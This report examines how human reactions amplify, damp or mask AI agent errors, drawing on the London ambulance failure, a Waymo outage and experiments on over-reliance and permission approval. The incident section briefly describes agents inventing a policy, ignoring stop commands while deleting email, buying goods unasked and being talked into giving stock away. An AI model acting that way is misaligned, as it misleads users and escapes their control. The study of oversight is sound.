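# Human responses that amplify or hide AI agent errors

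## What second-order human responses are and why threat models leave them out

A second-order human response is a change in people's behaviour that is caused by an AI agent's output and then affects the outcome or the agent's later inputs. An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal with some independence, rather than only answering questions. When an agent makes a mistake, the people who receive it may ring to check, abandon the system, work around it, exploit it or quietly put things right. Depending on the reaction, a small error can grow, shrink or vanish from the records. Researchers have described such effects in automated plants and public hazards since the 1980s, but threat models for AI agents seldom include them. A threat model is a structured account of what can go wrong in a system, how it could happen, how bad it would be and what would stop it.

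### A clinic double-books four patients

A clinic might use an AI agent to read patients' messages and book their appointments. Suppose the agent gives four patients slots that four other patients already hold. Those double bookings are the initial error, meaning the agent's own mistake before anyone has reacted to it. If nothing else went wrong, the harm would be a few people waiting an extra half hour.

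But the clinic texts an apology to everyone with an appointment that week, and on Tuesday sixty patients ring to confirm bookings that were correct. This is a correlated response, in which many people react in the same way at the same time because they saw the same output. The receptionists used to catch most clashes by scanning the calendar each morning. Now they are on the phone, so more of the agent's ordinary mistakes go unnoticed until patients arrive. By Friday the staff have stopped trusting the calendar and keep their own list on paper. The agent can't read that list, so it gives away slots that look free in the calendar but that a receptionist has already promised to someone else.

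Patients, receptionists and doctors are downstream people, a term for everyone who receives the agent's output or feels its effects. Their reactions have made the total harm much larger than the harm from the four double bookings alone, an effect called amplification. The phone calls clog the clinic but don't change the agent's behaviour. The paper list is worse because it causes new double bookings, which give the staff more reason to keep the list. This is a feedback loop, in which an effect changes its own cause.

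People can also shrink an error. A receptionist who spots a clash on Monday morning and moves one of the two patients to the afternoon is damping the error. If a doctor instead sees both patients by skipping lunch and tells nobody, the patients fare nearly as well, but the clinic's records show a day without errors, and a manager who reads them may decide that the agent is ready for a second site. The doctor has masked the error. Masking is a response that keeps an error out of the records, whether or not it reduces the harm. A patient who finds the slot taken and goes home without complaining also masks the error, and bears all of the harm.

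These reactions are ordinary. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews work from healthcare, journalism, defence and other fields. It describes "invisible compensatory labor", the effort people spend bridging gaps and resolving ambiguities to keep a workflow running. It also describes people who reject an accurate system after one visible failure, and others who approve whatever it recommends. The paper's model of how these risks reinforce one another is a proposal that still needs testing.

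Second-order responses are distinct from both errors that pass between agents and deliberate attacks. If a billing agent reads the double-booked calendar and charges both patients, the error spreads without anyone reacting to it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of incident reports for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates harm by design, misuse and cyberattacks from unintentional harm. Its three kinds of unintentional harm are failures of the AI itself, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which arises when a working system disrupts the setting around it. Second-order responses fall mostly under oversight and integration. The line between these responses and attacks is blurry, as Hoffmann acknowledges when she calls intention a spectrum. A patient who discovers that the word "urgent" gets an earlier slot is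 gaming the agent, but he only wants an appointment, and a defence designed for intruders will probably miss him.

### Where the idea comes from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and flight decks, where automatic controllers do the routine work and a human operator stands by. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) interprets an irony in Bainbridge's sense as a solution that makes the problem worse. Bainbridge argues that designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when something breaks. Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of when and how hard to act. An operator who takes over after months of watching may therefore make the process swing around its target. The operator then can't easily tell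 whether the original fault or their own corrections are causing the swings, and each further correction adds to their workload.

This is amplification within one control room. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, which is similar to masking but done by the control system instead of a person. Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies and her own observation, so it explains why operators behave this way but doesn't measure how often they do.

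In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) looked at the public rather than the operator, and asked why events that technical experts rate as minor sometimes do very great harm to society. They described scientists, news media, public agencies and circles of friends as "amplification stations", which strengthen or weaken signals about a risk as they pass them on. People then act on what they have heard, and their actions have secondary effects that others react to in turn. For example, when Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter.

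Their nuclear example matters more for a threat model because the reaction may have added to the physical danger. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, even though shutting down and restarting are the riskiest phases of operation.

Kasperson and colleagues argue that conventional risk analysis underestimates the overall risk because it neglects these wider effects, and that public concern can correct the estimate. They therefore do not treat the public as simply mistaken. Similarly, each of the clinic's patients has a good reason to ring, even though their calls together jam the line. The framework was a first sketch, and they left open whether it would ever predict a particular public reaction.

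The next step was to ask by what route a reaction gets back to the machine. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, studied reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. They proposed that designers publish "reward reports" stating what a system optimises and which kinds of feedback they considered. They distinguish three:

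- Control feedback is the system reacting to what it observes under fixed rules, as a thermostat does when the room cools. In the clinic, the agent sees a cancellation and refills the slot.
- Behavioural feedback is the system changing its own rules in the light of past results. A smart thermostat learns how quickly to fire the furnace. The clinic's agent would do this if its vendor retrained it on old calendars, including the ones staff had stopped updating.
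- Exogenous feedback is the surrounding world shifting in response to the system. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that video recommendations might push YouTube creators towards outrage and conspiracy. The clinic's patients might start booking two slots each, in case one falls through.

Second-order human responses usually begin as exogenous feedback, which lies outside the formal description that a reinforcement-learning designer writes. They can then affect the agent through any of the three routes. For example, if suspicious staff stop filling in a calendar, an agent that reads it will have incomplete information even if its underlying model never changes. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the same loops occur without reinforcement learning, when developers retrain ordinary predictive models on fresh data.

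### Why threat models miss them

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) observes that traditional threat modelling focuses on individual system components, which is part of the reason it leaves out second-order human responses. For the clinic, it would produce entries such as "model misreads a date" or "calendar returns stale data" but omit the receptionist's telephone. The paper recommends mapping social and emergent behaviour as well, but the cases it develops concern interactions among agents and adversaries who exploit them. Some hazard-analysis methods from safety engineering do account for people's actions.

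When threat models include people, they tend to represent them as a safeguard of constant strength. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every regime relies on. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, yet *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) finds that proposals typically don't specify what the oversight should consist of. At the clinic, the seemingly sound mitigation "Staff review all bookings" worked on Monday morning but had failed by Tuesday, because the agent's own error had put the reviewers on the phone.

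Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that overseeing today's agents wears down people's ability to oversee them. Users approve one prompt after another until they stop reading what they approve, and with long use they lose the skill to judge it. This is a position paper and some of its evidence on agents is self-reported, but its conclusion is in line with Bainbridge's. Frontier laboratories are open to the same criticism. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured safety argument, that a model lacked the ability to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) faults it for relying on human oversight without saying what that oversight would involve in practice, even though reviewers face time pressure, alert fatigue and more output than they can realistically read.

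This assumption has failed badly in older systems. Hoffmann recounts how a testing company used voice-recognition software to catch people sitting English tests for others. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings, which should have caused alarm. Two staff members had to agree to invalidate a result, and they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled visas based on those results. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably gave the software's flags too much weight, though nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

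Threat models otherwise place people at the end of the chain, as victims. The analysis stops at the harm, so it omits any second-order response. Chicago's police deployed ShotSpotter, a network of acoustic sensors that detects gunfire. According to Hoffmann, it led to roughly 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number, and officers then reached 911 callers later and made fewer arrests. Those callers may have had nothing to do with the sensors, but they were harmed by how officers responded to the alerts. A list of faults and victims leaves out that response.

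Leaving a human reaction out of a threat model amounts to predicting that it will have no effect. Analysts have a reasonable excuse for these omissions, since reactions are hard to predict and an analyst who tried to include every one would never finish.

### What 695 incidents record

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), gives the best recent picture of how agents fail around people. The team started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched by product name, tag and title and found 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates. They then read each candidate against its sources and rejected 255 because no real agent was involved, no actual harm had occurred, or the failure did not arise between an agent and a person, which left 695.

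Two researchers then described what had broken down in 200 of the incidents, chosen at random, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They also coded autonomy as low when the user took part in each of the agent's contributions and high when the agent led. They worked separately on 139 incidents and agreed closely. They ended up with twelve failure modes, several of which can appear in one incident.

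| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance of information | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility of the agent's actions | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 54 |
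| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 |

All twelve modes occur at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the agent is deployed, and not only on the model inside it. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen; an agent with permission only to report would have returned a list. When an agent built on the OpenClaw software began deleting a Meta employee's email, it didn't respond to the stop commands she sent from her phone, and she had to get to her computer to kill the process. Deployment settings therefore also affect how people can react. Someone who can't stop an agent or undo its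 work can still complain, cancel or shut the whole system down.

A few incidents show such reactions. The AI support agent at the coding company Cursor, which signed itself "Sam", explained a login bug by citing a policy that did not exist. Customers took this as official policy, complained publicly and reported cancelling their subscriptions. In another incident, customers of a vending business run by an agent based on Anthropic's Claude persuaded it over three weeks to give away goods and cut prices to zero, until the business went broke. Wang and colleagues classify the first incident as unclear role and the second as behavioural drift, which is fair for their purpose. An analyst of second-order responses would focus on the customers' behaviour in both.

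That is hard to do at scale because neither collection records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could reverse the outcome, or who bore the harm. A threat modeller would also want a field for what people did next.

The counts are also weak evidence of how common anything is. The team sampled 280 of the records its searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests a couple of hundred more among the rest. The high-autonomy cases are mostly recent, so comparisons across autonomy levels partly compare old systems with new ones. Most important here, public collections rarely include failures that somebody caught inside an organisation (damped errors) or that nobody noticed (masked errors).

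Of the 695 incidents, 453 involve low autonomy, and the collection goes back to 2016 and includes voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot as well as current agents. The fullest step-by-step evidence of human reactions, from a first mistake to a much larger failure, is older still and predates language-model agents, as with the London ambulance service's dispatch software in 1992. The human reactions in those cases, such as callers ringing again or staff losing trust, probably carry over to today's agents better than the timings and magnitudes do.

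## Mapping who reacts and how: the London ambulance dispatch failure

Before predicting how people will react to an agent's mistakes, an analyst needs to map who could react. The analyst starts from one initial error and answers five questions about each group of people downstream of it.

- **Who are they?** People who receive the agent's output are easy to list. The list also needs people who are waiting for something the agent should have arranged, and people who already correct its errors, even if nobody gave them that job.
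- **What do they see?** They rarely see the error itself. In the clinic, most of the patients who rang had seen only an apology text.
- **What can they do?** This includes acts that the rules forbid.
- **Where does the act re-enter the system?** It may change data that the agent reads. It may also use up something other people need in order to correct the agent, such as a phone line.
- **How long does that take?**

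A human action that doesn't affect the system again can still do harm, but it can't start a feedback loop. Safety engineers record much the same information in control diagrams, but a list is enough to begin with.

The failure of the London Ambulance Service's dispatch software on 26 and 27 October 1992 is a good case to practise on, because investigators traced people's reactions one by one. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) is the work of three outsiders: the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former industrial conciliator. The authority was responsible for the London service, but the team criticised it along with everyone else.

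The software followed fixed rules and did not learn, so it was not AI in today's sense. But it chose which ambulance should go to an emergency, and if that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the patient, the call taker could accept the choice and send it without consulting anyone. An AI agent doing the same job would depend on the same people.

### What staff could correct before 26 October

London's ambulance service covered about 6.8 million residents and took 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. Under the old paper system, a call taker wrote each emergency on a form and a conveyor belt carried it to a colleague, who looked for duplicates. An allocator responsible for one of three areas of London then picked a vehicle, and a despatcher phoned the ambulance station or had a radio operator contact the crew. The process was slow, and staff relied on memory to notice that two calls were about the same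 accident.

The new software needed the location and availability of every ambulance. A tracking system supplied the locations, and crews pressed buttons on a terminal in the vehicle to report their status. Both kinds of information were often wrong. Signals failed in radio black spots, and the channels jammed at shift changes when many crews logged on together. Crews in the middle of an emergency forgot to press a button, or drove a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. For months, an error in a formula also made the software miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

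The initial error to map is therefore a wrong location or status recorded for one ambulance. The software might then send that ambulance when another was closer, send two ambulances to one patient, or overlook a free one.

During months of partial use, staff had limited the effects of many of these errors. The computer printed each emergency on paper, and the allocator for each area worked with a radio operator and a despatcher. They could correct a vehicle's status by hand and override the software's choice. The service removed most of these safeguards when it switched to full operation at 7 a.m. on 26 October. Staff no longer had paper records or the boxes in which allocators kept notes on each vehicle, and they had to use only the vehicles that the software proposed. Managers had merged the three areas into one and rearranged the room so that allocators no longer worked with the radio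 operators. They also told staff and crews to minimise voice contact.

The inquiry found that the computer system worked the same way before and during the two days of failure. It sometimes responded unacceptably slowly, but overall it "did what it had been designed to do". However, the staff had become less able to correct it. On the afternoon of 27 October, the staff went back to the earlier method, which worked reasonably well for a week.

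This is close to a natural experiment on damping. Managers had changed several things at once, and they added call takers after the failure, so we can't tell from the comparison which safeguard mattered most. I still conclude that a supervised pilot measures the agent and its supervisors together, so anyone who plans to remove the supervisors should first find out how much they were correcting.

### Allocators and their screens

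Early on 26 October there were few emergencies, and staff coped. As the day got busier, wrong locations and statuses accumulated faster than allocators could find them. The allocators saw growing lists, and anything they could do about one list caused problems elsewhere.

When something didn't fit its records, such as a crew taking a different vehicle from the one allocated, the software added an exception message to a queue for staff to resolve. Staff couldn't clear the messages as fast as they arrived. Unanswered messages generated further messages, and the longer queue slowed the computers, which made it even harder to clear. The software didn't rank the messages by urgency, and older ones scrolled off the top of the screen. At one stage staff emptied the queue to speed up the computers. The inquiry thought this probably increased the number of emergencies with no ambulance on the way.

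Another list showed emergencies awaiting an ambulance. If a crew's status had not gone through the full sequence, the software put the emergency back on this list, even though an ambulance had already dealt with it or was on its way. These false entries looked the same as real ones. At one point the entries moved up the screen so fast that allocators lost more time trying to stop them from disappearing.

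Allocators also had good reason to doubt the software's proposals. When fewer ambulances appeared to be free, it proposed more distant ones, which took longer to calculate. A careful allocator would contact a vehicle to confirm that it was suitable. But selecting a vehicle on the screen locked it, so nobody else could dispatch it during the check. Checking one decision therefore made the shortage worse for everyone else. The same could happen with an AI agent if opening a case for human review freezes a record that other staff need.

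### Crews and the radio

Ambulance crews saw their orders on a small terminal. Some orders sent them far from their station, into streets they didn't know, when a closer ambulance was free. Sometimes they arrived late and faced an angry public. Stations could also no longer decide which crew would go, a freedom the crews had valued.

Crews could respond by pressing the status buttons in the wrong order or by taking a different vehicle. Either act fed another wrong status into the software, which made more bad allocations and frustrated more crews. This loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the queues. The inquiry wrote only that frustration "may have been responsible" for these acts, and some crews stopped pressing the buttons simply because the terminal kept failing to transmit.

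Crews could also call in by radio. In the month before the failure, frustrated crews made more voice calls, which crowded the radio channels. More of the computer's orders then failed to reach the vehicles, so crews called in even more often. Keeping voice contact to a minimum was a reasonable way to break this cycle, and it worked by one measure, since more of the computer's orders got through on 26 October.

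But crews and control staff had also used the radio to sort out wrong and duplicate orders. Without those conversations the errors went uncorrected, and South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry concluded that this cancelled out the benefit. Radio calls fed back into the system by two paths, one that amplified errors and one that reduced them. A company that closes its complaints line because an AI agent's mistakes have flooded it would run the same risk. Before anyone decides to block an act, the map should therefore show every path by which it affects the system.

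### The charge of wilful misuse

The service's managers had a simpler explanation, that some crews were deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry found circumstantial but no direct evidence that crews had damaged tracking equipment and withheld status reports. It judged that misuse would have been only one of many causes, and that deliberate withholding of reports was probably no bigger a problem than faulty transmission. The tracking equipment's supplier said that resistance in London was no greater than at its other customers.

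That judgement seems fair, although nobody can quantify it, because the computer's records look the same whether a crew withheld a status report, forgot it or lost it in a radio black spot. Managers had also hoped that the software would stop stations from choosing their own crews. The inquiry called this hope "misguided or naive", because crews could still send a different vehicle or fail to acknowledge an order.

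The map should record the act and the motive separately. A missing status leaves the software with inaccurate information whatever the reason for it. The remedy depends on the motive, because disciplining crews does nothing about a radio black spot, and better radios won't change the mind of a crew that resents the system.

### Callers who rang again

Callers saw none of the software's output, only that no ambulance had come, and many rang again to ask where it was. Each repeat call occupied a call taker, so people with new emergencies waited longer for an answer, their ambulances set off later, and more of them rang back. There were too few call takers to handle the extra calls. On 26 October the average wait for an answer peaked at around 10 minutes. The software also failed to recognise some duplicate calls, so a second call about the same patient could be mistaken for a new emergency.

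Officials at first mistook the reaction for the cause. Two days after the failure began, Virginia Bottomley, the Health Secretary, told Parliament that there had been "a dramatic increase in calls", as Hansard (1992) records. The service's managers likewise suggested that the two days had been unusually busy. The inquiry checked:

- The service carried fewer patients on each day than its daily average for October.
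- After the team replaced the unusual number of repeat calls with the normal number, total calls were only 6% above the October average.
- Even without that adjustment, the totals were within the range expected on 95 days out of 100.

The patient count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a failing service carries fewer people. One MP told Parliament about a woman who died after she and her husband waited 45 minutes for an ambulance and he drove her to hospital himself. People who gave up waiting would make the days look quieter than they were. The adjusted call figure is less affected by this problem, and it also suggests that demand was ordinary. The following February, Bottomley told Parliament that her earlier explanation was "not strictly accurate" (Hansard, 1993). By then the service had more call takers and was answering emergency calls in six seconds on average.

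An analyst can avoid this mistake by counting first contacts separately from repeats. The number of repeats depends on how many waiting people ring again and how often, and nobody can estimate it without separate counts.

The extent of the harm to patients is uncertain. Publicity at the time linked the breakdown to perhaps 20 deaths. The inquiry reported that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the service for a death in any of them. It did not dispute that patients had suffered long and distressing delays.

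### The crash on 4 November did less damage

A week later the software did crash. About three weeks earlier, a programmer at Systems Options, the company that wrote it, had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time the system sent out an ambulance. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November the memory ran out and the system locked up. Restarting the workstations didn't help. The standby server didn't take over, because Systems Options had set it up only for the paperless version of the system, and staff were using printers again.

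Staff listened to the voice tapes to make sure they hadn't lost any calls, then switched to paper, telephone and radio. The disruption was small, partly by luck, since few people call ambulances at that hour. It also helped that staff could see the system had stopped and that they had another way to work. On 26 October the computers were still producing orders, many of them wrong, and there was no paper to fall back on.

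A threat model that lists only component faults would probably have included this crash and missed the more damaging failure in October.

The service automated more slowly the second time. *The Golden Circle*, McGrath's study of the service's recovery, describes a control room that still ran manually through 1995 and a new call-taking system that arrived in 1996. The inquiry had recommended this kind of gradual approach, with printed records at first and software that only suggested vehicles until staff fully trusted it.

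### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

The London ambulance service's managers removed human checks from the dispatch system. Waymo built human checks into its driverless taxi service, but had problems when too many cars needed a check at the same time. Its cars are much closer to today's AI agents than the London software was.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before it goes. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to congestion in some places.

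Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. The lights began to fail around noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended rides. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and the car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of them. The company cautioned that the total includes stops caused by other traffic, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

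The second-order human responses came from the people the cars were blocking. The backlog was not one of these responses, because the requests came from machines. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Firefighters sent to the burning substation that had caused the power cut had to move a Waymo car before more fire crews could get in. Another stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

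These people were trying to damp the error, but the surge in requests had also delayed hotline answers, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, citing what Waymo told a public hearing in March 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. A plan that relies on human confirmation should specify how many confirmations people can give in the worst hour.

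Suspending the service didn't end the problem at once. The city identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., mostly after the suspension. These figures are rough because city staff had more urgent work than record-keeping. The power cut would also have disrupted traffic anyway.

It is also unclear whether the cars formed a full feedback loop. Stalled cars added to congestion, and Waymo lists congestion among the causes of stops, so one stop could have led to another. Testing this would require the time and place of every stop, which Waymo has not published. Since the power cut, Waymo has set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

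### Filling in the map

Much of the London map could have been drawn before 26 October, including the loops but not how strong they would be. Months of partial use had already exposed missing statuses, overloaded radio channels and exception messages from crews who swapped vehicles. The inquiry found that nobody had fully appreciated or tested how these would lead to further messages and repeat calls. A memo from December 1991 scheduled the full review of radio capacity for after the system went live.

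The table below lays out the map so that it works for any agent. The first row gives the question to ask in each column, and the other rows give examples from London and San Francisco. The inquiry didn't time the London reactions, so those delays are rough estimates based on the order of events. Readers can find feedback loops by looking for a path back that makes a signal in the same row or another row more common. For example, a caller who rings again ties up a call taker, which leaves more callers without an ambulance.

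| Person | Signal | Response | Path back | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who receives, awaits or corrects the output?* | *What do they actually see?* | *What could they do, allowed or not?* | *What data or shared resource does this change?* | *How soon?* |
| London allocator | More exception messages than anyone can clear | Leaves them or empties the queue | Unanswered messages generate more; emptying the queue can leave patients without an ambulance | Minutes |
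| London allocator | A doubtful proposal | Selects a vehicle while checking it | Colleagues can't send that vehicle | Seconds |
| London ambulance crew | An order to a distant patient | Presses buttons out of order or takes another vehicle | The software has a wrong status for its next decision | Minutes |
| London ambulance crew | A missing or mistaken order | Radios the control room | The call crowds the channel but may correct the error | Seconds to minutes |
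| London caller | No ambulance | Rings again | Other callers wait longer for an answer | Minutes |
| London caller | No ambulance | Drives the patient to hospital | The service's patient count falls, so demand looks lower | Same day |
| London manager | Missing status reports | Blames crews | Technical faults may go unrepaired | Weeks to months |
| San Francisco dispatcher | A stalled car blocking an emergency vehicle | Rings the company's hotline | The dispatcher has less time for other emergencies | Up to 53 minutes on one call |
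| San Francisco firefighter | A stalled car at the scene | Moves it by hand | The road clears, but the firefighter starts other work later | Immediate |

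## Predicting how people will react: what experiments show

A map of who could react lists many possible acts, most of which will never happen. An analyst can narrow the list by asking which of five responses each group is likely to show.

- Over-reliance means accepting the agent's output without enough checking, or absorbing its mistakes into one's own judgement. It is most likely when the agent is usually right, checking takes effort and the requests keep coming.
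- Over-correction means reacting to an error with more force than it needs. The usual conditions are a delay before a correction takes effect and people who don't count the corrections they have already set in motion.
- Withdrawal means ceasing to use the agent, or ceasing to heed it. People tend to do this after they have seen it fail, if they have another way to do the job.
- A workaround gets the job done by a route that the agent can't see, like the clinic receptionists' paper list. Expect it where staff answer for a result but may not switch the agent off.
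- Gaming means changing what the agent receives in order to get a preferred output, like the patient who writes "urgent". It takes a stake in the outcome, some control over the inputs and a guess about what the agent rewards.

One group can move through several of these responses. Within a week, the clinic's receptionists relied on the calendar, lost faith in it and then worked around it. Laboratory experiments cover over-reliance, over-correction and withdrawal best. Researchers have mostly studied workarounds and gaming in workplaces and on online platforms, where people have time to learn how a system behaves.

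### Learning an AI's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the fullest experiment on over-reliance, a series of studies with 1,401 people. In the main study, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each group were on balance more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sad, but people called 53% of all the groups sad, a slight bias.

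Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, on those 5,000 judgements. It called 65% of new groups sad. The network could do the task, since it scored 96% when trained on the correct answers. It leaned towards "sad" because the human judgements were inconsistent as well as slightly biased. A network that can't find a reliable pattern in the faces can still match its examples a little more often by answering "sad". Glickman and Sharot checked this explanation by training the network on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", and it reproduced the 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it called every group sad.

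A new set of 50 people then worked alongside the biased network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change their mind, which they did in about a third of the cases where the two disagreed. More important for a threat model, their first answers also drifted, even though they gave each one before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces. The share of groups they called sad rose from 50% when they worked alone to 61% by the last of six rounds with the network.

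With human partners in place of the network, people changed their answers in only 11% of disagreements, and their own judgement didn't drift. (Experiments on votes and popularity show that other people's choices can sway us in other settings.) Glickman and Sharot also swapped the labels. The final figure was 55% when they presented the network's answers as a person's, and about 55% when they presented human answers as an AI's. In the second case, people changed their answers in 32% of disagreements. So the network influenced people partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people thought they came from an AI.

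In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. They worked with three algorithms. One was always correct, one overstated the figure by about 25 points, and one made errors just as large but in random directions. The consistent overstatement raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, and by about 5 points in a longer follow-up. The random errors produced no reliable bias. The accurate algorithm cut people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. *Beyond Isolation* (von Felten, 2025) describes a similar benefit from unbiased advice in a disease-screening task. People in the dots experiment also thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

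An analyst can therefore check whether an agent's errors tend to go in one direction. If the clinic's agent always books follow-up visits ten minutes too short, staff may come to see that length as normal. If its bookings are too long as often as they are too short, staff probably won't learn either mistake, though each one still causes trouble on the day of the visit.

The effect also appeared with a real product. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, drew white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After people looked at these pictures, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such change.

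Glickman and Sharot describe their result as a feedback loop. Their main study measured each step once, from people to network and from network to other people, but they didn't retrain the network on the second group's answers. The study therefore doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing if the loop repeated. Glickman and Sharot also don't know how long the learned bias lasts.

### Approving what an agent asks to do

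Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over other evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. With today's agents, it shows most clearly in the permission requests that many of them make before running a command or deleting a file. Software has asked for consent like this for years, with poor results. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier findings that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed software, and that they accepted consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate.

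Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they do object when they see a whole course of action instead of a single command.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who stops it. A research vendor did this for Anthropic with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Working on code that wasn't theirs may have made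 the testers less careful, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Although this is one company's test of one kind of work, it is the most direct measurement of how often human approval stops a dangerous action, and the rate is far below what most threat models seem to assume.

Many people also turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds that gaps in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

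Experience seems to change how people supervise agents, not just how much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the reasons for interrupting give it only modest support. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Someone who steps in because an agent is slow has not necessarily noticed that it is about to make a mistake.

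Software practitioners describe a similar mixture. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. Yet 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People probably overstate their own care in self-reports, but if these are roughly accurate, errors that look routine are the most likely to get through.

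*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the obvious remedy, asking less often, with discouraging results. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved every action individually. Another first set standing rules for categories such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group using them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, they had approved 133 when prompted. The two designs differed in several ways, so the cause is uncertain, but fatigue from the number of prompts can't be the whole explanation.

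Reviewers may lack the means to judge an agent's work. After fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh concluded in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that overseers need to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, control it and act in time. A permission prompt gives them control but often does little to meet the other three needs.

### Over-correction in the beer game

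People who notice an error can still make it worse. The classic demonstration is the "beer game", a management exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, analysed how people play it.

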